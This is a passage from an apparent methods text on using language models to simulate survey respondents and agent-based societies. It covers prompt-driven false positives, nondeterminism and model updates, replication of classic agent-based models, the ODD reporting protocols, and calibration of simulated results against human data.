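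A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, which a reviewer would probably accept without question, this still happened for about 70%. That is similar to the 61% in "False-Positive Psychology", but trying another prompt takes far less work than running another experimental condition.

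A highly accurate model can still produce a false difference between groups if it makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. Suppose 20% of the sentences in each of two parties' manifestos are right-wing, and a model wrongly labels another 4% of one party's sentences and 1% of the other's as right-wing. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but with 2,000 sentences per party it would show a significant difference (24% against 21%, p = 0.02) where there is none.

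The error rates depend on some debatable decisions. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, then treated the remaining human labels as correct. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, not from information in the original datasets. They also counted a result with p = 0.04 under human labels and 0.06 under model labels as a wrong conclusion, although the two barely differ. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but remained frequent far from it. The models are older than today's best, and larger ones made fewer errors, though with diminishing returns.

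The most effective remedy was to analyse a smaller set of human labels instead of the model labels. With 1,000 human labels, the error rate fell to about 20%. Even 100 human labels gave fewer false positives than a full set of model labels, although such a small sample will miss many real differences.

### Why more simulated respondents do not help

In the manifesto example, labelling more sentences would make the false difference more significant. Adding simulated respondents has the same effect, and a researcher can add as many as the computing budget allows.

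Hou and Wang calculate what happens when 45% of people would answer yes to a question but a model's personas answer yes 50% of the time. A 95% confidence interval is supposed to contain the true figure in 95 of 100 samples. The first column of results below shows the typical error, which combines random noise with the model's fixed five-point error.

| Simulated answers | Typical error | Intervals that contain the true 45% |
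|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 10.9% |

Collecting ten times as many answers improves the estimate only slightly, because the error can never fall below five points. The interval becomes almost useless because it keeps shrinking around the wrong number.

P-values shrink too, as the earlier comparison of 51% with 50% showed. A researcher who keeps adding real participants until the result is significant needs money and some luck, but in a simulation almost any difference in the model's behaviour will become significant if the researcher calls the model enough times.

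Asking the same personas again adds even less. Hou and Wang show that repeated calls average out the randomness in each persona's answers but not chance differences in which personas the researcher used. Ten answers from each of 85 personas are not equivalent to one answer from each of 850 personas, let alone 850 people.

A more useful measure is the number of real respondents a simulation is worth. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate this number from questions that people have already answered. They build confidence intervals from more and more simulated answers until the intervals miss the human averages too often. They then adjust for the extra width they built into the intervals to get the equivalent number of people. On American opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents, the most of the eight models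 tested. On school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 or fewer. These figures are averages over many questions, so a model may be worth much less on a new question unlike the others.

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared simulated and real respondents more directly, using World Values Survey questions from four countries and six models. They drew small random samples of real respondents and checked whether the sample's average or the simulated average was closer to that of the full survey. The sample's average was closer 47.5% of the time with one person, 60.8% with two, about 86% with 16 and 97.6% with 128.

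## Repeating a simulation when the language model changes

Two researchers can use the same model name, settings, personas and prompts and still get different answers. The software may draw different tokens, a busy server may round numbers differently, or the company may have updated the model. The company may also have withdrawn the model altogether. Researchers can't control most of this, unlike the wording of a prompt.

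### Random draws

At temperatures above zero, a second run of a simulation draws a new random sample from the same model. Averages usually change little between runs. If a model answers yes half the time, the share of yes answers among 1,000 simulated respondents will typically differ by about two percentage points. The randomness matters more for a digital twin, where one changed answer changes the prediction about a real person.

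Researchers who run a model on their own computers can repeat the draws exactly by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. *Investigating LLM Variability in Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval* (2025) ran two small downloadable models five times each, with a different fixed seed each time, so other people can reproduce the variation between runs as well as the average.

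Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue that researchers should compare distributions of results instead of expecting identical output. They propose running a task several times and reporting the average and the spread. A rerun would succeed if its result fell within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the reported average. For example, they ran Google's Gemma 4 model on a labelling task about political advertising. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 when labelling is perfect, were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

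A margin of two standard deviations of those scores is only about 0.002, so a rerun that scored 0.516 would fail, although the difference hardly matters. With a very unstable model, the margin would be so wide that almost any rerun would pass. It would be better to base the margin on how large a difference would change the study's conclusion.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* begins its explanation with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds 4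 + 4 first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The values computed for a researcher's request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. These small differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the text can change too.

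A forum post with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that in the company's test, standard software produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of one prompt. With software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running downloaded models. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so researchers can repeat a simulation exactly at higher temperatures.

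Users of commercial models can't install this fix, and many can't set the temperature to zero either. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to seven commercial models, each through two online services. The models judged whether documents about medical devices met a requirement, choosing from a few labels as in a survey question. Of the 14 deployments, eight rejected temperature zero, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

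The other two were the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on Anthropic's service and on Amazon's. In five runs on one day, the label changed on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic and on none through Amazon. That difference could be chance, but the full text changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic and 2 through Amazon, so even an exact version name doesn't fully identify what produced an answer. Across all 14 deployments, the number of prompts whose label changed on a single day ranged from 0 to 18.

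Suzuki also ran Gemma 4 on a dedicated machine with the fix for batches, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. Without the fix, when eight programs sent requests at once, the text changed for 58 of the 70 prompts and the label changed for 5. The output still depended on the type of graphics processor and some software settings, so a researcher has to record those too.

Small differences can have larger effects when the model has more to do. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models write code to analyse records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They ran each of 48 combinations of model, temperature and prompting strategy ten times. Even at temperature zero, identical settings sometimes gave different estimates of the relationship between a department's number of appointments and its rate of reappointment, mainly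 because the code prepared the data differently, for example in how it treated missing values. Most runs, like a human analyst, found no significant relationship, but a few found one.

When Suzuki turned the reasoning down, labels changed on more prompts in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. This is the opposite of what one might expect if writing a lot before answering caused the same problem in reasoning models.

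### Updates and withdrawals

An undated model name often refers to whichever version the company currently offers. The best-known dispute about such changes concerned GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June 2023 versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. The paper originally reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, which *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) quotes.

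People disagreed about whether GPT-4 had become worse. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 2.4% means the model was systematically wrong. That would happen if nearly all the numbers in the first test were prime and the model's usual answer had switched from "prime" to "composite". The model could switch in this way without losing any mathematical ability, but the switch would still change a study's result.

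GPT-4 also became less willing to answer opinion survey questions, which matters more for silicon samples. To distinguish such changes from ordinary variation, researchers need to know how often a single version gives different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also reported this, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

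The problem persists. The same article describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Suzuki found a smaller change in Gemini 3.8 Flash. All five runs on each day gave the same labels, but the labels for one or two prompts changed between the two days. The model's name had not changed, and an outsider can't tell whether Google had altered the model, the software or the hardware.

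One name can also cover several models at once. In *The invisible orchestrator*, Sampaio (2025) points out that ChatGPT-5 routes each request to one of several sub-models, depending on the request. The time of a rerun may also matter, since *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles in a model's performance.

Once a company withdraws a model version, nobody can rerun a study on it and measure how the results differ. Anyone who wants to repeat the study has to use another model, and Cummins's results suggest that the answer could then be quite different.

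To study replication, the political scientists Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in 2024 repeated the same labelling tasks over several months with language models and with paid crowd workers. The models' results varied more between runs than the workers' did, and the variation affected later statistical estimates. The exception was a version of Llama that the researchers had installed on their own computer. Its results varied less than the workers' did.

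Barrie and colleagues conclude that commercial models are a poor basis for replication because researchers can't regenerate the output exactly and the result depends on one tool that may disappear. Researchers can't rehire the same crowd workers either, but a different crowd should give similar totals.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison is uneven because it sets several models against a single pool of workers. Separate groups of research assistants might disagree more. The objection is fair for differences between models, but it doesn't explain why a single commercial model's results change over several months.

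### A stable simulation can still be wrong

Some simulations hardly change when they are repeated. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) repeated its simulated experiments after six months. In one condition, every GPT-4 subject answered 19 both times, a level of agreement that would be rare among real people.

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested both stability and accuracy in a study described in *Consistently Wrong*, on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They repeated a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples through Prolific, a site for recruiting paid participants, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen, a Chinese model family. The combined data had 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

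They generated the respondents in three ways, and compared how consistent the results were between waves:

| Source of the answers | Average pass rate for consistency |
|---|---|
| One prompt that asks for a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated in sequence | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas, then expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best method was therefore about as stable as surveying new samples of people, but much less accurate. Average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency.

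Stability also varied by subject. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while opinions of products, multi-question scales, and relationships between variables were much less so. Marketing researchers often run studies to find these less stable kinds of results.

Stability and accuracy can differ this much because a rerun tests only the model. Reusing a fixed list of personas could make a simulation more stable, but it would not make the personas more realistic. Three weeks is too short to show how well these methods would work after a major update.

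A simulation can be too stable. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes comparing how consistently personas and people repeat their own answers, and counting it as a failure too when a persona is more consistent than people. Participants in Park and colleagues' study sometimes gave different answers two weeks later, so a digital twin that always gave the same answers would be unlike them.

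### Saving the answers and saving the model

If researchers save the simulated answers, other people can repeat the analysis, whatever has happened to the model since. The files are usually small enough to share. Vilhuber argues in *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* that archivists are familiar with this problem. Economists already save what they get from online services, and relying on a commercial model is much like relying on licensed software that others may not have.

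Saved answers are not enough to repeat a simulation. A reader needs the model to find out what would have happened with another question or persona, or whether the file contains the researcher's first run or the best of twenty.

A dated version name helps while the company still offers that version. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study with 554,940 simulated answers about cultural tastes, used two models with dated names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The third was "deepseek-reasoner", which doesn't tell a reader which version produced the answers. Downloaded weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, solve more of the problem:

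| Reason for a different answer | Does a dated name fix it? | Do downloaded weights fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | No | Yes, with the same seed and no rounding differences |
| Rounding on a busy server | No | Yes, with suitable software and the same hardware and settings |
| An update behind the same name | Usually | Yes |
| Withdrawal | No | Yes |

### Open and closed models

Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model such as Gemma 4, while a closed model stays on its company's servers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera prefer open models for this reason. Running an open model takes some technical skill and a suitable graphics processor, but they say renting the processor often costs only $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models and tasks in their book.

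Downloading a model doesn't guarantee identical answers. Suzuki could not run one Qwen model with the fix for batches, and *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024) cites evidence of instability in both open and commercial models. Most developers of open models also don't fully disclose how they trained their models, so training leakage can be as hard to rule out as with a closed model.

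Closed models may also perform better, as they did in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025), which tested how well language models propose statistical models of people's choices. GPT-4o, which did best in Huang and colleagues' comparison, is also closed. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that larger models and models with greater reasoning ability often did no better on their labelling tasks, so it makes sense to test both open and closed models on the task at hand.

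If an open model matches the human benchmark about as well as a closed one, there is little reason to choose the closed one. If the closed model is clearly better, using only an open one would make the study easier to repeat but less accurate. A researcher can instead publish the closed model's raw answers and also run the study on an open model. Others could then repeat the open version for as long as they keep the weights, and any gap between the two sets of results would show how much the finding depends on a model that may become unavailable.

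## Simulated societies: what agent-based modellers learned about replication

Social scientists were building artificial societies decades before they could use language models as the agents. In an agent-based model, a researcher gives many simulated agents a few rules, lets them interact and studies the resulting group pattern. In Thomas Schelling's model from the early 1970s, households that prefer to have some neighbours like themselves end up in segregated neighbourhoods. The researcher writes the rules, so anyone with the code can read them. Even so, Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, observed that apart from a few classics, nobody but the original developer had replicated most of these models.

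To replicate an agent-based model, someone usually writes a new program from the published description and checks whether it gives the same results. This tests whether the results follow from the rules in the paper or from something else in the original code, and it involves no new data about people.

### Making two models agree

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) knew of only one earlier case in which anyone had shown two different models to be equivalent. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, they tried to make Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's large artificial world, reproduce the results of Axelrod's much simpler model of culture.

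Axelrod's agents are villages on a square grid. Each has five cultural features, such as dress or religion, and each feature takes one of 15 values. The program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one feature at random. If the two villages share that feature, the first village copies another feature on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore become more similar, while neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Surprisingly, the number of cultural regions left at the end rises and then falls as the territory gets larger.

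Epstein and Axtell stopped Sugarscape's agents from moving, put one on every cell and gave them Axelrod's cultural rule. On grids of 5 × 5 and 10 × 10, the results were statistically indistinguishable from Axelrod's. On a 20 × 20 grid, Sugarscape produced an average of 9.2 cultural regions, compared with 16.3 in Axelrod's model.

The mismatch probably came from the order in which agents took turns. Sugarscape went through a shuffled list, so every agent acted once before any acted again. Axelrod's program picked a village at random for each turn. The team had noticed this difference but thought it too small to matter. But when a program makes 400 random draws from 400 villages, about 37% of the villages get no turn. When Sugarscape also drew agents at random, the mismatch disappeared.

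Axtell found another discrepancy two months later, while preparing to write up the results. In Axelrod's model the active village copied its neighbour, but in Sugarscape the neighbour copied the active agent. The difference matters at the edges of the grid, where villages have fewer neighbours. The model was simple, but its written description still left enough questions open that the two teams had to meet to settle them.

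Axtell and colleagues distinguished three grades of agreement:

- Numerical identity means that both models give exactly the same numbers. Researchers can't expect this when the models involve chance.
- Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests can't tell the results of many runs apart.
- Relational equivalence means that both models show the same qualitative relationship, such as a number of regions that rises and then falls.

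Before the fix, Sugarscape failed the distributional test on the largest grid but passed the relational one, because it still had fewer regions there than on the 10 × 10 grid. Relational equivalence would be enough for Axelrod's main claim, which was about the rise and fall in the number of regions. The team also noticed that almost any two models will look indistinguishable on the distributional test if there are only a few runs, so a modeller who wants to show agreement has a reason to do fewer.

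Matching the models also let the team change one assumption at a time. When they allowed the agents to move, the average number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1. The cultural diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depended on agents staying in place.

### A result that depended on one symbol

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) proposed a way for strangers to cooperate even if they never meet again. Each of 100 agents has a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. When an agent meets another at random, it donates if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. The giver loses 0.1 points and the receiver gains 1 point. After several such meetings, the program compares each agent with another, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance, apart from occasional mutations.

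Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model from its description. Their results matched the published ones when agents had three or more chances to donate per generation, but not when they had one or two. They then built a second version independently of the first, and its results matched those of their first version rather than the original.

The published description did not explain what happened when two agents had equal scores. Edmonds and Hales had broken ties at random. When they let the agent whose turn it was win every tie, their results matched the original almost exactly. They also tried changing "less than or equal to" to "less than" in the rule for donating:

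| Share of meetings with a donation | 1 chance | 2 chances | 3 chances | 10 chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Rebuilt, ties broken at random | 5.1% | 42.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Rebuilt, current agent wins ties | 2.1% | 4.4% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| "Less than" instead of "less than or equal to" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tolerance can't fall below zero, so under the original rule every agent has to donate to any agent with exactly the same tag, including its own relatives. Under the stricter rule, an agent with zero tolerance can take donations without ever giving any, and its offspring take over the population.

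Further tests supported this explanation. Nearly all donations were between agents with identical tags. When Edmonds and Hales added a tiny random change to each inherited tag, so that offspring were no longer exact copies, the donation rate with three chances fell from about 74% to between 1.5% and 5.1%, depending on the rule for ties. With ties broken at random, about 75% of meetings still led to a donation when every agent's tolerance was fixed at zero, although tolerance was supposed to be central to the model. (With the original's rule for ties, cooperation did not get started in this test.)

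Riolo and colleagues concluded that agents could establish cooperation by donating to others with sufficiently similar tags. Edmonds and Hales replaced this with a much narrower claim, that cooperation can arise if agents are forced to donate to exact copies of themselves and groups of copies can reproduce. The original program worked as intended, and rerunning it would have reproduced the published numbers. Edmonds and Hales concluded that nobody should trust a simulation until someone has independently replicated it.

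Other well-known models had similar problems. In 1986, Axelrod published an influential model of how social norms evolve. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, got the opposite results by running it for longer, changing some parameters slightly or replacing arbitrary assumptions. Axelrod also ran famous tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The second tournament, from 1980, was not systematically reproduced until *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025).

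### Writing down what the program does

Ecologists proposed a standard format for describing agent-based models in 2006. They called it ODD, for "overview, design concepts and details". As Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, explain, an author has to describe seven things:

1. the model's purpose, and the real-world patterns by which to judge it;
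2. the agents and their surroundings, with every variable that describes them;
3. what happens at each step, and in what order;
4. the ideas behind the design, such as which behaviour the author imposes and which emerges;
5. the starting conditions;
6. any outside data that the model uses as it runs;
7. the full rules for each process.

ODD's third item, properly completed, would include the order of turns, which differed between Sugarscape and Axelrod's model. The seventh should include what happens when scores are equal. ODD helps less when nobody has noticed that a rule matters. Riolo and colleagues could have copied "less than or equal to" into an ODD description without realising that cooperation depended on it. To find out, a reader would have had to change the rule and run the model again.

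Grimm and colleagues revised the format in 2010 and 2020. The 2020 version improves the guidance and adds a short summary for the journal article, links to the relevant code, places to explain design choices, and the real-world patterns in the first item. Descriptions had often been incomplete, partly, they say, because authors described the model in their heads instead of the one on the computer. Their advice is to "describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

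A full ODD description often takes five to ten pages and ends up in a supplement, where reviewers may not read it closely. The share of papers using ODD grew significantly only in the life sciences. *VISA* (2026), which proposes a more structured alternative, argues that ODD's plain-language descriptions still leave too much room for interpretation. It adds that ODD's many extensions have made documentation more work without making models more reproducible.

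### Many rules can produce the same pattern

A complete description and a successful replication show that a model's rules produce the pattern, but not that people follow those rules. In Schelling's model, households become segregated because of their preferences, but banks that refuse mortgages in certain areas could produce a similar map. So even if a model reproduces a real city's segregation, we don't know which of the two caused it.

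Suppose researchers have ten equally plausible sets of rules for how people form opinions online, and eight of them lead to polarisation. A modeller who tries one of the eight and gets polarisation has learned little, because the match rules out only two of the ten and raises the chance that the modeller has the right rules from 10% to 12.5%. Additional patterns help if they separate the remaining candidates. If each one eliminates half of them, three more patterns reduce the eight to one. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match several patterns even if its rules are wrong, so it helps to choose the patterns before adjusting the model.

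*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* is a recent example of a match with one pattern. In it, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) studied 33,299 chatbots in a simulated online society. Communities formed around a shared language and, among the English-speaking bots, around similar content. They concluded that the bots mimic homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. But a bot might join a community simply because it continues whatever text it receives, in the same language and on the same subject. People have other reasons to seek out similar people, and the presence of communities can't distinguish between these explanations. (The lead author works for a company called Artificial Societies.)

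### A believable town

Agent-based modelling had lost ground to the analysis of digital data by the 2010s, partly because critics found its agents too simple. Language models offered a way to answer this objection. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a sandbox town of 25 agents that could remember events, make plans and talk to each other. The researchers interviewed the agents about their memories and plans, and crowd workers rated how believable the answers were. They also tracked how information spread and relationships formed in the town, and argued that both matched what one would expect of people.

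Many similar simulations followed. Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 of them to see how researchers had validated them against the real world. Fifteen used only subjective methods, such as asking people whether the agents seemed human or noting a resemblance to a known social pattern. Another seven relied mainly on subjective methods, supported by something more objective. Some researchers asked a language model to judge whether the agents were realistic.

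Believability is weak evidence because people are poor at telling human text from AI text. Believable text may also reveal little about the behaviour a simulation is meant to predict. Researchers often simulate social media to learn how a change to the feed would affect users. Several compared the agents' posts with real ones, but the effect of a new feed depends more on who reacts to whom, and when. Agents could write convincingly human posts and still share far more or less than people do. Researchers did compare behaviour with human data in OASIS, the million-agent platform, and found that agents followed the crowd more strongly than people do when rating comments.

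Larooij and Törnberg also found that most studies relied on a single run, and that none had tested enough alternative settings to show which ones mattered. For a claim about societies, one run is one observation, even if it has a million agents. If one simulated society polarises, the usual 95% interval for the share of runs that would polarise is about 21% to 100%. Twenty runs that all polarise would raise the lower limit to 84%. Language models make each run much more expensive than a traditional model does, so researchers have a reason to do fewer runs.

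More recent work has not solved these problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes validation methods as "nascent".

### Rules that nobody can read

When Edmonds and Hales suspected the rule for donating, they could find it in the program and change one symbol. Researchers can't do this in a simulation run by language models, because the agents' rules are spread across billions of numbers in the model's weights, and even someone who has downloaded the weights can't read the rules from them. Researchers can change the prompt and see what happens, but they may not know what else the new wording has changed.

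A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the phenomenon the simulation is supposed to produce. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of language-model agents spontaneously developed shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg replied that leakage from the training data could produce the same results, and the original team answered that the effect survived their controls. Traditional agents can't have this problem, because they follow only the rules the modeller has programmed.

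Small errors can grow much larger when simulated agents interact, because each agent reacts to what the others do. Simulations of single respondents have no such chain of reactions. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma using "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Without mistakes, they cooperate in all 20 of their moves. If one defects by mistake in the second round, the other retaliates in the third, the first retaliates in the fourth, and so on, which reduces their cooperation to 55%.

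Small changes in a prompt can have large effects in this game. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff, presenting this as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, the format alone changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by only one point, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

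The format could have changed each decision directly, so this does not prove that the errors built up through interaction. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied such build-up much less than the sensitivity of individual models. Some errors may cancel out instead. A researcher could test for build-up by comparing the effect of a change on agents' first moves with its effect after many rounds.

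### Extending ODD to language models

*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adapts ODD to these simulations. It adds five sections, on the agent's memory and possible actions, its persona, the models and their settings, each request to a model, and validation. The section on requests replaces the behavioural rules in a traditional model. Modellers use it to report the exact instructions, how the program turns an agent's memories into text, how it converts the reply into an action, and what it does if the reply makes no sense.

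To show why such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a simulation by Flint Ashery and colleagues with a different language model. In each round, paired agents from a group of 24 each choose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if their choices match and losing 50 if they don't. Eventually the whole group settles on one letter. The original study found that groups favoured one letter even when individual agents showed no preference.

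The researchers ran a baseline and seven variations 20 times each. In the baseline, 35% of the groups settled on the letter M. Six of the variations, such as listing memories in a different order, gave between 30% and 55%, which is compatible with chance. The seventh variation's prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer predicting a player's choice. All 20 groups then settled on M, about three times as fast.

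The original paper did state that the model answered as an observer, but a reader could easily miss this because the obvious way to write such a prompt is to address the model as a player. The paper left only one choice open, how to handle an unreadable reply, and that choice made no difference because fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable. With 20 runs per version, the test could have missed moderate effects of the other choices.

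Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether someone rebuilding each one would have to guess at any details. None of the papers fully specified its main request to the model. The papers omitted or only partly reported 77% of the details about building prompts and handling replies, and 93% of papers did not report how often the program failed to read a reply. Only one person coded the papers, so these figures are rough. Nobody has yet tested whether the new format helps people rebuild a simulation.

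### Simulations as thought experiments

Many modellers never meant to forecast real societies. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, Axelrod (2003) valued simulation as a way to discover surprising consequences of simple assumptions. Schelling's model describes no actual city, but it is useful because it shows that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it.

Researchers can defend language-model societies in the same way. They could change how a simulated feed ranks posts, keep everything else the same and see whether the agents split into hostile camps. Unlike Schelling's households, these agents can argue, tell stories and invent norms, which matter in real societies and are hard to express as simple rules. Anthis and colleagues point out that in such exploratory work, finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

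Larooij and Törnberg agree that language and shared stories are the best reason for optimism, but they doubt that such simulations can work as thought experiments. Schelling's model is explanatory because a reader can follow every step from the rules to the result. If agents polarise for reasons hidden in a language model, the researcher has replaced one unexplained process with another. This objection is serious for claims about mechanisms but matters less for generating hypotheses, which can come from anywhere as long as someone later tests them on people.

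Ye and colleagues would require stronger evidence for stronger claims. Even for an exploratory result, they want researchers to show that it doesn't come from a single prompt, run or model. For a claim about a mechanism, they also want researchers to vary the agents' memory, how they interact, their environment and how the outcome is measured.

A claim about a mechanism also needs a test that could prove it wrong. If the feed causes polarisation, the agents should stop polarising when they see posts in random order. Edmonds and Hales ran a similar test when they fixed tolerance at zero and found that cooperation could survive. Replacing the language model with a few simple rules would also help. If the pattern remains, the simpler model is a better explanation, and if it disappears, something about the language model matters. Either way, applying the result to people requires human data.

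Ye and colleagues hold claims about policy to the highest standard, because officials or companies might act on them. In Downes and colleagues' review, however, papers that made such claims described their main request to the model less completely than papers about mechanisms, averaging 0.72 out of 2 against 1.00. The difference could be due to chance or to the greater complexity of policy simulations.

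## Correcting simulated data with human data

To apply a simulated result to people, a researcher needs human data, but there is more than one way to use them. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies:

- Validate, then simulate: the researcher shows that a model's answers resemble people's in some studies, then uses the model alone in related ones. For example, Xie and colleagues found that models behave much like people in trust games, and argued that researchers could use them to study human trust more broadly.
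- Simulate, then validate: the researcher tries many ideas on the model and tests the most promising ones on people.
- Statistical calibration: the researcher collects human and simulated answers to the same question, estimates the model's errors and removes them from the result.

A researcher who validates a model and then uses it to simulate a new study never asks people the new study's question, so the only reason to trust the result is that the model did well on other questions.

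### When a model could replace people

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out the conditions that must hold before researchers can rely on a model in this way. One is that there is no training leakage, because leakage would exaggerate how well the model does on new studies.

Hullman and colleagues describe a way around this condition for researchers who only want to know how accurate a model is. These researchers can list every scenario they care about and test a random selection on people. For instance, an economic game with four possible numbers of players and ten possible budgets has 40 versions. The model's accuracy on a random selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 40, even if the model has memorised some of them.

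The other condition is that the model's errors do not bias the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even a very accurate model can fail this condition if its errors differ between groups, as in the earlier example of party manifestos.

### How small errors bias a comparison

Suppose a population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and that Democrats would donate an average of $20 to some cause and Republicans $22. If a model predicts $19 for Democrats and $23 for Republicans, the errors cancel out and the overall average of $21 is correct. But the predicted difference between the parties is $4, twice the actual difference of $2.

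A researcher would usually estimate this difference with a regression, which measures how an outcome changes with a predictor:

donation = a + b × party

Here party is 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, so b is the difference between them. If we call the model's error e (the simulated answer minus the human one), the bias is:

bias in b = covariance of party and e / variance of party

The covariance measures how far the error rises or falls with party. In this example it is 0.5 and the variance of party is 0.25, so the bias is $2. The bias would be zero only if the error were unrelated to party. Real simulations make this kind of error. For example, Smith found that Pew's digital twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

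Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, generated artificial data in which a model's yes-or-no labels were 90% accurate, then used the labels as the outcome in a regression. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the intervals did not account for labeling errors. That figure comes from one artificial example and could be higher or lower with other data. But effects in social science are often small, so even a low error rate can change a conclusion.

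To check whether a model's errors are harmless, a researcher needs human answers to the question being studied. The researcher can also use those answers to correct the simulation.

### Adding back the error

In any group, the average human answer equals the average simulated answer plus the average gap between the two. Calibration takes advantage of the fact that these two parts can come from different samples. The researcher simulates N new cases, which is cheap, and estimates the gap from n people who have answered the question and whom the model has also simulated:

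corrected average = average simulated answer for the N new cases + average of (human answer − simulated answer) for the n people

Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 Americans, and 34% of them say the country spends too little on welfare. The researcher also asks 500 real people the same question and simulates each of them. Of the real people, 20% answer "too little", compared with 35% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation is 15 points too high for this group, so the corrected figure for the full simulation is 34 − 15 = 19%.

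The corrected figure differs from the 20% in the human sample because the model's estimate was higher for those 500 people (35%) than for the 10,000 new cases (34%). This suggests that the human sample included a few too many people who favour more spending, and the correction adjusts for that. The model's 15-point error cancels out, so even a badly biased model can help if it can predict to some extent who is more likely to say "too little".

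In the donation example, the researcher would have to correct each party separately, because the overall gap is zero and a single correction would change nothing. With many groups, the researcher can instead use the method Ludwig and colleagues propose, which is to predict the model's error from people's characteristics and subtract it. This works only if those predictions are good.

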